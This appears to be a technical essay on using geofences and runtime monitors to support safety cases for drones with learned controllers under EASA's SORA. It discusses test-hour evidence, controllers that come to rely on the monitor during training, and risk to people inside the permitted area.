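EASA accepts failure-free test flights as evidence of a drone's reliability at the lower levels: 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. These give 95% confidence that the drone loses control at most once in 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, respectively. Since only some losses of control send the drone towards the boundary, these rates are cautious estimates of the demand rate. EASA does not consider the method feasible from SAIL IV upwards.

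The test hours count only if later flights take place in similar conditions. A learned controller can fly over green wheat for 300 hours without a fault, then head for the road the first time it flies after the field turns yellow. EASA requires the test flights to cover the full range of conditions in which the operator wants to fly. Designers can list most of these conditions for a conventional autopilot, such as wind, temperature and payload, but they may not know that the colour of the crop affects a neural network.

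Several measures reduce this problem, but none removes it entirely. The operator can, for example, use the vehicle only in conditions that the tests covered. Schopferer and colleagues suggest that a monitor could confine a learned component to daylight or to certain phases of flight, much as a fence confines a drone to a field. This works for conditions that a simple sensor can measure.

A fence also makes it less risky to collect the missing hours. EASA lets an operator start in SAIL II and apply for SAIL III after 3,000 hours without losing control. SAIL III allows flights over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre instead of 500. However, differences in the drone's configuration must not undermine the evidence. Developers who retrain the controller every month might never collect 3,000 hours on one version.

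The operator can also stop relying on the demand rate by having the crew ground the drone after every trigger until someone has found and fixed the cause. Each version of the controller then creates at most one demand before it is withdrawn. If the fence fails on one demand in 100, the chance that a new version ever causes an escape is about 1%, whether it heads for the boundary every hour or once a year. The rule is weaker for fleets. If 25 drones with the same software all turn towards their boundaries at once, for example because of a date error, the chance of at least one escape is about 22%. Introducing new versions on one drone at a time reduces this risk.

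### Controllers that come to rely on the monitor

The fence can also raise the demand rate. If a monitor corrects every dangerous action during reinforcement learning, the controller may never learn to avoid such actions itself.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this by training 880 controllers in simulation to keep a pendulum upright or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target, much like the barrier functions that slow a car near a geofence. After training, the researchers tested each controller 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it. The table shows the average success rates for one learning method and one type of monitor, with ten controllers per row.

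| Task | Penalty in training when the monitor stepped in | Success with the monitor | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes become dependent on the monitor. Of ten controllers trained on the same task with the same settings, some became dependent and others did not, depending on the random numbers used in training. A penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it in the two-dimensional task. The controllers that performed best without a monitor had trained without one and received a penalty for each violation. Training this way is acceptable in a simulator, but not on a real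 drone beside a road.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers for a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadcopter that also decide how long to wait before their next command. With the monitor and its penalty switched off, the controllers needed to send commands more often, and one measure of how far the quadcopter strayed tripled. In a variant with fixed waiting times, the monitor overrode the pendulum's controller on 80.6% of steps. Such a system may be safe, but its simple backup issues most of the commands.

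This kind of dependence can greatly increase how often a fenced drone escapes. A survey drone that makes 40 turns per flight could learn to fly straight at the boundary and let the fence turn it round. If the fence is out of order on one flight in 1,000, almost every one of those flights would end in an escape. With half-hour flights, that is one escape every 500 hours, 20 times the limit of one every 10,000 hours. If the autopilot headed for the boundary on only one flight in 1,000, the same fence would allow one escape every 500,000 hours.

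*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers the best theoretical reply. It treats the monitor as part of the environment in which the controller learns. If the monitor blocks every action that would lead out of the safe region and allows all others, a controller that learns to perform optimally with the monitor performs as well as any safe controller could. Training with the monitor therefore sacrifices no performance, and the controller causes no violations while it learns. In experiments on a standard set of simulated tasks, controllers trained with the monitor caused no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of controllers without one.

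*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports similar results from experiments with another type of monitor. Controllers that trained with the monitor performed better with it afterwards, and the system switched rapidly between the controller's commands and the monitor's corrections less often.

These results answer a different question from those of Hamilton and colleagues, so the two only seem to conflict. Oh and colleagues prove that relying on the monitor is harmless while it works perfectly, but their proof doesn't cover what the controller does when the monitor has failed. A fence designer has to care about that case, so the 34% in the table is more relevant than the 92%.

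The type of response probably also affects whether the controller learns to rely on the fence. If the fence gently corrects the course and returns control to the autopilot without penalty, the controller can learn to depend on that help. A fence that cuts the motors ends the flight, so a controller rewarded for finishing surveys has an incentive to stay away from it. Designers could therefore include the gentle correction in training, with a penalty, and treat every power cut as a failed flight. Before the first real flight, they can run the finished controller in a simulator with the fence off and count how often it crosses the boundary. This directly estimates the demand rate, but only for the conditions that the simulator reproduces.

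### Harm inside the fence

A fence replaces only the verification that would otherwise protect people outside it, so the autonomy must still be verified to protect anyone inside. If one person is working in the 18,000-square-metre survey field, and the drone crashes at a random spot and endangers 10 square metres, it hits the worker in one crash out of 1,800. With one crash in 100 hours, the worker would be hit once in 180,000 hours. If every hit is fatal, that is more than five times the rate EASA's target allows.

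Every false trip causes another crash. To meet the target with the worker in the field, the drone may crash at most once in about 560 hours, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 1,700 hours of flying without a crash. Asking the worker to leave is much easier. SORA's rules encourage this by giving the lowest ground risk to areas where the operator can ensure that only people involved in the operation are present.

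SORA covers deaths on the ground and in the air, but not damage to critical infrastructure or invasions of privacy. It excludes drones that carry people. EASA also excludes carrying weapons and other dangerous goods that create additional hazards. A fence limits where the vehicle goes but not where anything it fires or releases will land, so the containment levels can't show that an armed drone is safe.

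How much verification a fence can replace therefore depends largely on whether the operator can keep people out of the permitted area. A driverless lorry in a closed quarry can work with nobody nearby, so a reliable fence can provide much of the safety case. A driverless taxi passes pedestrians inside its permitted area on every trip. A fence can keep it out of closed streets, but its developers still have to show that it won't hit anyone on the streets where it is allowed to drive.
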